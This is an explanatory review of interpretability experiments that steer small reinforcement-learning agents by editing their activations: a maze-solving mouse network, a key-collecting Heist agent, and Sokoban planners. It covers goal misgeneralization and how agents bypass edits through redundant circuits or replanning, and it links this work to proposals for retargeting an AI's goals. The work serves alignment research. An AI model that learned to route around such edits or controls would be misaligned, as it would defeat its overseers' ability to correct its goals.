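For this measurement, the researchers removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. The paper shows the unedited mouse's scores only as a heatmap, without an average, so we can't tell from these two averages how much the edits added. A separate plot groups scores by the target's distance from the direct route between the start and the top-right corner. The edit raised scores at every distance, with the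 largest gain, about fivefold, for targets close to that route. Editing several channels also worked better than editing one channel more strongly.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better than writing that location into the 11 channels. The two should have had about the same effect if the cheese influenced the mouse only through those channels, so Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they had not found.

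That inference is reasonable, but some of the gap could arise because later layers respond less well to the edit than to real cheese. Real cheese produces a patch of moderate values in each channel, with a different shape in each, while the edit inserts one number per channel. Copying the 11 channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square, and scoring the result in the same way, would help to separate the two explanations. Other evidence does point to redundancy. When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse sought the cheese only slightly less.

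### Subtracting the cheese, adding the corner

The researchers had made a simpler edit before they found channel 55. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be all 32,768 activations at the same layer when the maze has walls $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $p$. Write $p_0$ for the mouse's starting square and $\varnothing$ for a maze without cheese. The cheese vector is

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, p_0) - A(m, \varnothing, p_0)$$

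The researchers subtracted this vector from the layer's activations, or added it to them, at every step. On the starting square, subtracting it gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change, so subtracting the same vector only approximates removing the cheese.

The approximation was good enough to redirect the mouse. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse went toward the corner instead, and its chance of standing still or turning back hardly changed. As a control, the researchers added random numbers of similar size to the same activations, which made the mouse move incoherently. This suggests that the cheese vector did not work merely by disrupting the network.

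Adding the vector did almost nothing, which ruled out the researchers' first idea, that the vector represented a general desire for cheese that an editor could turn up or down. Grietzer suggested that it represents the sight of cheese at one place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and vectors did transfer only when the cheese locations were within roughly two squares of each other. In two mazes that the researchers show, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behavior as removing the cheese. In a third it did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

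Turner, who supervised the project, then looked for a vector that would strengthen the other goal. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the very corner of the grid. Turner took a maze $m$, opened such a path to get a second maze $m^{+}$, and computed

$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m^{+}, c, p_0) - A(m, c, p_0)$$

Turner's post and the paper's appendix use this order of subtraction. The formula in the paper's main text reverses it.

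| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | almost no effect | mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right corner | mouse heads for the corner more often | almost no effect |

Turner could not explain why subtracting the corner vector failed. Grietzer's account of the cheese vector suggests that the corner vector may represent an open path to the corner. Most mazes have no such path, so subtracting the vector would remove something that isn't there. For both vectors, the edit worked only when it contradicted what the maze image showed.

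At half strength, the corner vector had a minor effect in Turner's example maze, and at full strength it had a large one. Raising the coefficient to 5 or 10 added little, and at 20 the mouse's choices became incoherent. The vector also worked in other mazes, though not always as intended. In one, the mouse went up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a very small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one, probably because small mazes sit in the center of the picture, surrounded by walls, so their top-right corner is near the middle of the grid.

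Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, although the researchers had expected the two to interfere. Information has spread only a short way by this layer, so changes near the corner and near the cheese affect mostly different positions in each grid, unless the cheese is close to the corner. That may be why the edits combined so well, so the result gives little reason to expect that overlapping vectors would too.

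Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks from the original project. The mouse trained with cheese only in the corner square never left its route for cheese, so there was nothing to subtract. The technique worked on the rest, though the evidence was weak for the 2×2 mouse, which rarely went for the cheese. All of these networks share the same design and task. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found no channels in its key-collecting agent that were specialized the way channel 55 is. Turner conjectured that vectors made in the same simple way would change the behavior of language models, where steering vectors have since become a common tool.

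### Did the edit change a goal or a belief?

A commenter on the forum version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might only encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. Turner replied that changing this belief is one way to redirect the motivation. Any motivation must consist of simpler computations that don't look like motivation individually, so there may be no better answer to where the motivation "really" is.

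The commenter's description fits the evidence more closely. In the model of choice from the previous section, moving the mark changes the agent's picture of its situation, $b$, but not the value it places on outcomes, $R$. The mouse also treats the false target like real cheese. When the researchers patched in channels from a maze whose cheese lay far from the top right, the mouse usually ignored the implied location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. Editing these channels can change where the mouse looks for cheese, but nobody has shown an edit that makes it want something else.

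The distinction between changing the target and changing only its location makes little practical difference for a mouse in a maze, which goes to the marked location either way. It matters for Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search, which requires a place in the network where a new kind of target can be set. Channel 55 can only be given new coordinates for the old kind. The distinction would also matter in an agent with memory, which might reach the false target, find nothing there and stop relying on the mark. This network keeps no memory between steps and receives the same edit at each one, so it cannot learn that the mark is wrong.

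### Where retargeting fails

The edits worked much better in one part of the maze than in others. The researchers measured this using the seven of the 11 channels they considered effective. For targets on the direct route from the bottom left to the top right, the path probability was about 0.9, but the mouse goes that way without any edit, so the high score is weak evidence that the edits work. For targets 25 steps off the route, the score was below 0.3. Average scores also fell as mazes grew, perhaps because a larger maze has more squares far from the route. Turner's earlier impression, from looking at individual mazes, was that the edits worked less well in small mazes.

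When retargeting fails, the mouse usually carries on to the top-right corner without getting stuck or wandering. The edit has moved only one of its two goals, and the mouse competently pursues the other, which training left in place by accident. This matters most if the developers wanted the mouse to avoid the corner. The vector from the small maze failed in a similar way, since the mouse navigated competently to the middle of a maze, where nobody had tried to send it. Subtracting the cheese vector carries the same risk, because a mouse that no longer notices the cheese heads for the corner.

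Evidence that the mouse kept its other abilities is mostly indirect. It could not have scored 0.65 or more on paths across a whole maze if it had begun to walk into walls. The cheese vector's small effect on standing still and turning back also suggests that these abilities survived. The evidence for where the breakdown begins comes from only a few coefficients in a few mazes, and the safe range may well differ from maze to maze.

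The mouse can bypass an edit mainly through redundancy within a single forward pass. Real cheese can still attract it through unedited channels, and the corner attracts it through parts of the network that a cheese edit doesn't change. These experiments don't test whether further learning could also bypass an edit, because the researchers did not retrain the network with an edit in place. A mouse that kept receiving rewards for real cheese while channel 55 marked a different location might learn to rely on its other cheese-tracking circuits.

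Mini and colleagues made all their main edits at the same layer, so we can't tell from their results whether editing at another depth would have been safer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels represent directions instead of places. A high total in channel 121 means "go up". At decision squares in mazes with cheese in the training region, the cheese was upward in 99.5% of cases with a high total. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of such cases, but the cheese was upward in only 39%. By this layer, the network was often already directing the mouse to the corner.

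Setting channel 121 to zero helped in mazes chosen to suit the edit. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the unedited mouse found the cheese in 40% and the edited mouse in 52%. In 3.5% of the mazes, the edited mouse failed and the original succeeded. An edit this late in the computation suppresses a direction regardless of where the cheese is, so it would presumably do harm wherever the cheese was above the mouse. Other channels can also easily override it. In one maze, zeroing 16 of the most important channels in this layer changed many of the mouse's action probabilities, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

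The late edit and the midway edits had different purposes, and the researchers scored them on different mazes with different measures. A fair comparison of depths would require making the same edit at each layer of one agent and scoring it the same way.

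## Editing every layer of an agent that collects keys in order

A 2026 University of Cape Town master's thesis, supervised by Jonathan Shock, comes close to making that comparison in the key-collecting agent from earlier sections. The researchers tried the same simple edit at several depths of one network and recorded which target the agent went for. They also trained probes on most of the layers, so we can check whether a target is easiest to change where it is easiest to read.

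The agent plays Heist, which belongs to the same collection of generated games as the cheese maze. Each level is a maze with a gem and up to three colored keys, and each key opens a lock of its own color. The agent must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. In levels with no keys, the agent walks straight to the gem.

The agent's network follows the reduced design of *Understanding RL Vision*. It has five convolutional layers, compared with the mouse's 15, followed by three fully connected layers, fc1 to fc3, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. This small network could not learn the game from the usual few hundred fixed levels, so the researchers trained it on an unlimited supply of new ones. After about 800 million steps, it reached an average reward of 9.99, where finishing a level earns 10.

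When the researchers removed all the locks, the agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it still collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. An edit that broke this trained habit but left the agent's navigation intact would show that its choice of target can be changed separately from its ability to reach it.

### One set of channels for every target

The mouse had channels dedicated to cheese, so this agent might have separate channels for blue and green keys. To test this, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with a single object at the end of one arm. They recorded one walk through it and made four versions of the picture at each step, which differed only in whether the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. Then they averaged each channel over its whole grid.

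The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. A channel's four averages rose and fell together during the walk, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. Correlation ignores constant gaps between the averages, and the network encodes the object mainly in those gaps. For example, if a channel had values of −6, −5 and −3 on the way to a blue key and −4, −3 and −1 on the way to a green one, the correlation would be perfect, and only the gap of 2 would distinguish the keys.

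Tracking activations over whole levels showed where the gaps come from. In some channels, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the activations around that key jump to nearly zero. In one level, the average activation of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. The researchers call this spatial gating and think the negative values suppress later objectives until the agent has completed the earlier ones.

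These recordings do not show whether a channel tracks the agent's target or just what is in the picture. The T-shaped maze contained only one object, so the object in view was also the target. In a full level, the target changes when a key disappears, so a channel that only tracked the remaining keys would give the same readings. Telling these apart requires a case where the agent pursues something else while the picture stays the same, and the edits provide one.

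The channels may also appear shared because each one mixes several features that a better method could separate. To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the agent performed at 102% and 99.6% of its original level, respectively. The autoencoders' features behaved like the original channels, and single features could redirect the agent toward several kinds of object. The researchers concluded that the sharing is real. That is plausible, but an autoencoder of this size has enough features to copy every channel, using one for its positive values and another for its negative ones. Only the penalty for using many features at once discourages copying, so the result depends on the strength of that penalty.

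### Switching targets with one number

If the level of activation identifies the target, then shifting the level might change the target. The researchers added one constant $c$ to every activation in a layer:

$$h'_i(p) = h_i(p) + c$$

Here $i$ is the channel and $p$ the position in its grid. The entries of this steering vector are all equal, so it contains no information about where anything is. Unlike the edit to the mouse's channel 55, it cannot point the agent to a place. If the agent still walks to a key, it must be finding the way with its own perception of the maze.

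A convolutional layer normally adds a constant, called a bias, to each channel at every position. Raising every bias in the layer by $c$ would therefore make this change permanent. The steering vectors that Glass and colleagues studied could not be made permanent this way because the components they edited only multiply their input by weights.

The researchers tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each of its four arms, varying which arm held which object. The unedited agent took the blue key in 93% of trials. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the edited agent went for each of the other objects, at the most effective offset reported for that object and layer.

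| Layer | Green key | Red key | Gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1a | – | – | 50 |
| conv2a | – | 75 (at +0.30) | 12 (at +0.40) |
| conv4a | 94 (at +4.8) | 52 (at −5.8) | 3 |

The switch to green is the clearest success. Changing one number turned a 93% preference for blue into a 94% preference for green, and the agent had to navigate to the green key for a run to count as green. Steering vectors built to attract the agent to an object or repel it from one, as in the mouse experiments, gave much less precise control. At extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, though it still usually collected something.

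The cross-shaped maze is an easy test of competence because each object is at the end of an open arm. In a normal level, the green key can be behind the blue lock. An agent that headed for the green key first would walk competently to the lock, and might stay there while the offset was in place. Unlike noise, an offset that fails leaves a capable agent with the wrong target, as happened when the mouse went on to the corner. At −5.8 in conv4a, nearly half the trials ended with something other than the red key, and in many of them the agent probably collected another object.

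Nobody could have predicted the right offsets from the size or sign of the activations. A positive offset produced green in conv4a and red in conv2a. The researchers found the effective values by trying many, which also makes the best results look somewhat better than they are. If the true rate of going for the red key were 50% at each of 20 offsets, and each offset got 50 trials, the highest observed rate would typically be around 63%. This effect hardly matters for the jump to 94% green, but it could partly explain the rise to 12% gem at a single offset in conv2a.

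*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) studies this problem in a simpler setting, a grid with two routes from a start to a goal. The network learned only to reach the goal, and the researchers then tried to make it prefer one route. They chose the strength of each edit using validation trials kept separate from the final test.

### Closing off parts of the maze

Spatial gating suggests a more targeted edit. If negative activations mark places as worth visiting, setting them to zero should make the agent treat those places as finished. The researchers clamped activations to zero around three arms of the cross and left the fourth alone. The maze did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere. In every trial it went to the unclamped arm.

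They then shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent avoided a clamped region whichever object was in it, so clamping works on places. The offset, by contrast, changes which kind of object the agent pursues, wherever that object is. To send the agent to the green key by clamping, an editor has to know where the key is in each maze and clamp the other places the agent might go.

Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of every chosen region, whatever was there. The researchers found these 13 by backward elimination, which starts with all the channels and drops them one at a time as long as the edit still works. Leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%, so the signal is spread over several channels. However, the other 19 could not restore the old behavior on their own. This edit worked better than zeroing channel 55 in the mouse, which kept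 seeking cheese. The 13 may not be the smallest possible set, since dropping channels in another order might leave a different one.

The researchers did not train the agent further with either edit in place, so it is unknown whether the agent could learn to work around either one.

### An edit that works for the wrong reason

According to the researchers, the offset imitates progress in the game. Activations rise as the agent collects keys, so raising them all makes the network respond as if the blue key were already gone, and the agent targets the green key next. On this account, the edit changes how the agent represents its situation, as the edits to the mouse did, but not its preference for the fixed order.

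A rough calculation is consistent with this account. Channel 18 rose by 11.8 over the level, so if three keys contributed equally, each would account for about 3.9, and an offset of +4.8 would be a little more than one key's worth of progress. The peaks in conv2a, at +0.30 for the red key and +0.40 for the gem, also match the order in which the agent would normally reach them. But the account doesn't explain why a negative offset in conv4a led to the red key. Lowering the activations should make the game look less advanced, which would favor blue. The researchers suggest that there may be some kind of wraparound, but say they are uncertain.

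Even where the account fits, the offset differs from what happens in a real game. Collecting the blue key changes activations mostly around the key, while the offset raises them everywhere, including in channels that normally stay level or fall at that moment. The resulting pattern may never occur in normal operation, even if each channel's average is typical. The later layers may turn this pattern into steps toward the green key because it crosses the same thresholds as the real one, or because it disturbs the competition between targets in a way that favors green. Behavior alone does not show which explanation is right. The researchers warn that the offset may not use the pathway by which the agent normally selects a target.

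The problem was worse in a third experiment. The researchers set one channel at one position to various values in a maze that forked toward all four objects. Different ranges of values drew the agent to different objects, as would happen if magnitude encoded the target. However, most of the successful values were far above the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces, so they show what the trained weights can be made to do but provide little evidence of how the agent chooses without intervention.

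Clamping to zero is stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which −1 means the value from the opposite situation. If we take channel 18's averages early and late in the level as the two situations, setting it to zero at the start of the level would be a dose of about −1.1, which is close to what the network itself produces when a region is finished. The researchers also predicted the result from the gating they had observed, whereas they found the useful offsets by search. However, the network may never produce a rectangular block of exact zeros across many channels, even if zero is a normal value for each channel.

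The role of the negative values is also less certain than the gating account implies. Many networks, including the one in *Policy Gradient Steering*, pass activations through a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a ReLU comes directly after conv4a, it turns both −12 and −1 into zero, so clamping a negative value to zero doesn't change what the later layers receive. The clamp would then have to work by erasing positive values in the same region. The edit would be just as effective, but the negative regions would be a byproduct of the signal that guides the agent.

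Activation patching could test the progress account. An experimenter could record the layer's activations just after the agent collects the blue key, insert them into a run where the key is still there, and compare the agent's choices with its choices under the offset. If the choices matched across many mazes, including ones where the offset fails, the offset would probably be working through the same mechanism as collecting the key.

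### Are the middle layers the best place to edit?

The thesis argues that edits work in the convolutional layers because they change the choice of target before the network turns it into movement. Edits in earlier layers would interfere with the agent's representation of the maze, and edits in later layers would disrupt its movement. The main evidence comes from linear probes that predicted the current target and the direction to move in. The table gives their accuracy in percent for four of the convolutional layers and the three fully connected ones. Scores between 20% and 25% are about chance.

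| Probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

As the thesis describes, the target comes before direction. The target is most readable in conv3a and fades afterwards, while direction is most readable in fc2. The maze-solving mouse is similar, since the direction channels that *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* describes come well after the cheese channels.

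But the two stages overlap considerably. Probe accuracy for direction is already 63.6% in conv3a, less than four points below its peak, and a probe can still read the target from fc2 three times out of four. Editing conv3a would risk disturbing both the target and the direction. The target scores may also overstate how much of the choice of target the network has computed by that point. In a normal level the target is the first key in the order that is still on the board, so a probe can infer it from which keys are visible. The Craftax probes in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* had the same weakness.

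In conv1a, the probe on the whole layer did no better than guessing, yet single channels identified objects with more than 90% accuracy: five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer can ignore every other channel, so it should do at least as well on the same task. Either the single channels were tested on an easier task, or the larger probe was badly fitted. The thesis takes the scores to mean that the network detects objects very early, in separate channels, and combines them in conv2a.

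Loss of information is a less convincing explanation for the sharp drop in the probe's score at fc3, which the thesis attributes to compression into the final action probabilities and value estimate. Those probabilities determine which way the agent moves, so a competent agent's direction should be easy to read from them. The probe may have trained poorly or be predicting something other than the agent's next step, so its low score is weak evidence about what an edit to fc3 would do.

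The gem results count against the warning that early edits distort the agent's perception of its environment. The offset reached 50% gem in conv1a, the first layer, compared with 12% in conv2a and 3% in conv4a. The researchers suggest that an edit in conv1a can bypass the learned order because the network has not yet combined the objects into a choice of target.

Both could be true if the edit stops the agent from detecting the keys. The agent would then go straight to the gem, as it does in levels without keys. The conv1a offset would be a perceptual edit, like the one that hid buzzsaws in CoinRun, and the agent would be acting sensibly on a false perception of the maze. Researchers could check this by putting the edited agent in a maze with keys and no gem. If it wanders past the keys, it has probably stopped detecting them. If it goes to the red key, the edit more likely changed the order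 of its preferences.

The claim that editing fc1 or fc2 would disrupt movement is a prediction, because the reported interventions all act on convolutional layers. The closest evidence is that the mouse could still reach the cheese after researchers zeroed the "go up" channel in its last convolutional layer. This suggests that a crude late edit can leave movement partly intact, though that layer still comes before the fully connected ones.

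The best layer to edit also seems to depend on the target. In the reported results, conv4a was best for green, conv2a for red and conv1a for the gem, so the most effective edits were in earlier layers for objects that come later in the normal order. With three objects and one network, this could be chance. If the pattern is real, it may mean that moving the agent one step along its sequence only requires changing its representation of progress, while skipping the sequence requires an edit before the network has applied the order.

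A stricter comparison of the layers would scale the offsets to each layer's normal activations, since an offset of 0.3 in conv2a could be a larger disturbance than 4.8 in conv4a. It would also use full levels with locks, where a confused agent has more chances to fail. Few experiments on small agents are set up to compare layers. *Policy Gradient Steering* fixed the edited layers in advance and compared its own method, which edited two layers, with methods that edited one, so a difference in results could come from the extra layer.

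It is unclear how far the comparison extends beyond this agent. Most of the results come from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one moment in training. Spatial gating also appeared in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted, so anyone who trained the agent further would have to search for the 13 channels again. The researchers also think a full-size convolutional network or a transformer might solve the same game differently.

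## Editing the plan of a puzzle-solving agent

The edits to the key-collecting agent changed which object it walked to. Sometimes an editor wants to keep an agent's destination and change only its route, for instance because the shortest route runs past something fragile. This is possible only if the agent plans its moves in advance and stores the plan somewhere. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such an agent and rewrote its plans while it played.

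### The puzzle and the agent's memory

Sokoban is a puzzle game on a grid, eight squares by eight in this version. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets by walking into the boxes. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game for trying out moves. Its network has three layers, and each layer keeps a memory, called the cell state, with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass builds on the previous one. The memory carries over to the next move, so the agent can begin a plan on one move and finish it several moves later, unlike the maze-solving mouse, which computed everything afresh at each step. The agent solves more levels when experimenters make it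 stand still for a few steps before it starts.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan in pieces, one for each square. They defined two facts about a square $s$:

- $C_A(s)$ is the direction from which the agent will next step onto $s$.
- $C_B(s)$ is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off $s$.

Both take one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can only label a square after watching the rest of the game, because the label depends on what the agent does later.

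They then trained a linear probe for each fact and each layer. The probe gives value $k$ the score $w_k^\top g(s)$, where $g(s)$ holds the layer's 32 numbers for that square and $w_k$ is a vector that the probe learns. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board, a check that the Craftax probes had failed. Probes that also used the eight neighboring squares were hardly better, so the agent seems to store each part of its plan at the square that part concerns.

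The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, show the agent's plan. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and the agent drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately over the 15 passes.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

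To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type, all the boxes and targets are in the same part of the board, and the agent can walk there either way. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Left alone, it takes the short one. The edit uses a probe's vector $w_k$ as a steering vector and adds it, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the memory at a chosen square. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 1. The edit has two parts:

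1. Along the short route, the researchers add the "never" vector. They repeat this at every step until the game ends.
2. At the start of the long route, they add one direction vector. For the agent's path, it goes on the first square of the route and gives the direction from which the agent would enter. For a box, it goes on the box's starting square and gives the direction of the push. They repeat this part only until the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

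A run counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successful runs over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five separately trained probes or five random probes with vectors of similar length. The standard deviation follows each average.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box push, trained vectors | Box push, random vectors |
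|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked well and varied little, but the random ones varied widely. Five success rates cannot average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 unless at least one is roughly 70% or higher, so at least one random vector also sent the agent the long way round most of the time. That may be because these levels offer only two routes, and a disturbance all along one leaves only the other. The box pushes in layer 3 are the clearest result, since random vectors almost never worked there. The 200 levels are also less varied than 200 separate designs would be, because the researchers designed 25 of each type and made the rest by rotating and reflecting them.

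A success requires solving the level, so the score measures competence as well as the intended effect. An agent merely confused by the edit would rarely push all four boxes onto their targets. The decoded plans also suggest that the agent was still planning coherently. In the examples, four steps into the game, arrows run along the long route, although the researchers had added a direction at only one of its squares. The agent's own planning supplied the rest. This is a small-scale version of what Wentworth hoped retargeting a search would do, except that the researchers changed a step in the plan, not the goal.

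The score does not distinguish between never finishing the level and finishing it by the short route. The second failure would be worse if the short route ran past something fragile.

### Stronger edits and better solutions

Bush and colleagues also varied the strength $\alpha$ and put direction vectors on up to three squares of the long route. The success rate fell when the edit was too weak to change the plan or so strong that it pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares raised the success rate when $\alpha$ was low but lowered it when $\alpha$ was high. An editor can therefore make weak edits to several squares instead of a strong edit to one.

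The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play. In 200 "Cutoff" levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels because it always pushed the first box onto the nearer target at once, which sealed the corridor. Given a few steps to wait and plan, it solved most of them. The researchers tried to get the same result by editing the agent's plan, marking either the corridor's mouth as a square the agent would step onto or the first box as one it would push out of the way. They stopped editing as soon as the agent had moved that box.

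Both edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but they worked in different layers. Marking the agent's path was highly effective in layer 2, where marking the box did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts in layer 2 or just after it. Adding a path through the corridor before that check could then lead the network to move the box. After the check, only the box's own route could still be changed. However, layer 3's output feeds back into layer 1 on the next pass, which complicates this account.

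### Harder levels and single channels

Handmade levels with a good second route are an easy test for a plan edit. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited an agent of the same design in difficult standard levels, where most alternatives to its plan are bad. Simply adding a probe's vector was not enough there. They raised the score of the desired direction to a fixed value $\alpha$,

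$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at a square and $p$ the probe's vector for that direction, and they set the scores of the other directions to zero.

Editing a box's planned direction changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as moving a box against a wall when its target lay elsewhere. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. The agent's evaluation of a move can apparently override an edit to its plan. This protects its competence, but an editor can't rely on forcing a move that the agent evaluates as a mistake.

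Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent's path had been easier to edit than the boxes' routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same network as the 2024 study, offers an explanation. It reports that the agent's stored path affects its moves only when it is not pushing a box. The handmade walking levels tested only that situation, while the standard levels mixed walking and pushing.

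In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also edit the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, the output that each layer passes on, and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Editing the box channels changed the next action in 86.3% of 10,000 cases, only slightly better than the probe's 82.5%. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked 98.9% to 99.7% of the time, but that is closer to overriding an action than to changing a plan.

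Finding a plan also seems easier than working out how to change it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question Bush and colleagues had studied, but not their findings. The teams recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. They were better at locating the plan than at editing it, and they missed that the agent plans from both ends.

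Knowing the channels let the researchers edit the planner itself as well as single plans. On boards larger than the 10×10 ones used in training, the plan faded before it reached the target. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 extended the plan further, and the agent then solved one type of winding level on boards up to 25×25. Before the edit, it had failed on boards larger than 15×15. With a multiplier of 1.4 on a 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and the rest of the activations became chaotic. The range of useful multipliers was narrow, as was the range of useful strengths for Bush and colleagues' edits.

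### How replanning undoes an edit

All these edits face a difficulty that the memoryless mouse did not pose. Suppose someone edits the plan once and then leaves the agent alone. On the next pass the network receives a board on which the short route is still open, and it updates its plan from that board. Each layer revises its cell state by a rule of the form

$$c_n = f\,c_{n-1} + \text{new content}$$

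where $f$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that survives a pass. If $f$ were 0.7 and the new content stayed the same, an edit of size 1 would shrink to 0.34 after one move of three passes, and to 0.04 after three moves. Adding the edit again at every move would hold it between about 0.5 and 1.5.

However, the edit will also change the new content, because the network computes it partly from the edited plan. The network may rebuild the short route or extend the long one. Fading may also matter less than the rule implies. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the old cell state with its average value at the start of every move, the agent's performance fell by only 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level, so the hidden state carries most of the plan from one move to the next.

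The most direct evidence that replanning undoes edits comes from the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. When two routes were equally good, an edit could lock the agent into one of them. When an edit imposed a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one once the editing stopped, and followed it. Language models recover in a similar way when they return to the original question after steering has pushed them off topic. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their edits to the agent were too local. They changed only the square where the agent, box or target was at that moment, so the rest of the board still held pieces of the old plan.

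Bush and colleagues' main experiment doesn't show how long an edit lasts, because the "never" vectors stay in place until the end of the game. The agent could have achieved the same high success rates whether it had accepted the new plan or kept trying to rebuild the old one. The variation without the "never" vectors is more informative because all editing ends once the agent has taken the first step or made the first push. Success rates fell in this variation, much further for the agent's path than for the boxes. Bush and colleagues suggest that avoiding squares marked "never" matters more when the agent plans its own path than when it plans routes for boxes.

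Replanning could produce the same pattern. An agent that has taken one step along the long path can turn around, but to undo a push it has to walk to the far side of the box, which may be impossible in a corridor. The success rates don't distinguish an agent that turned back from one that never took the long path. A cleaner test would apply both parts of the edit on the first move only and record where the agent went.

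In the Cutoff levels, the agent did finish on its own after the editing stopped. But the edit had led it to a better plan than its original one, so further planning gave it no reason to switch back.

An agent can also keep following a bad plan after the edit ends. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a route of 7 squares and another of 13, and wrote both into the agent's hidden state before its first move, without the last two squares of each. The agent filled in the missing squares of both routes and then chose the longer one. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the agent chose the short route.

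The reason is that channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the route with the strongest activation suppresses the others. The agent normally prefers short routes only because they connect first. A single edit may therefore last if it leaves the new route nearly complete and the old one no further along, even if the new route is worse. This evidence comes from one constructed level, but it is consistent with the failure of the edits that changed a single square and left the rest of the old plan intact.

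The agent doesn't always switch to a better route when one becomes available. In five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a game to open a shortcut. The agent took the shortcut in three and kept to its old plan in the other two. When an edit stops blocking the short route, the effect is similar to removing a wall, so some edits may keep their effect simply because the agent doesn't reconsider its plan.

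How quickly an agent rebuilds its plan probably depends on its design. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to newer Sokoban agents that make only one pass per move. An agent with two layers began with a less complete plan than one with four, but caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well. Anokhin and colleagues did not edit the plans. In an agent like the two-layer one, an edit on the first move would come before much of the plan had formed, and the agent would keep forming it for several moves.

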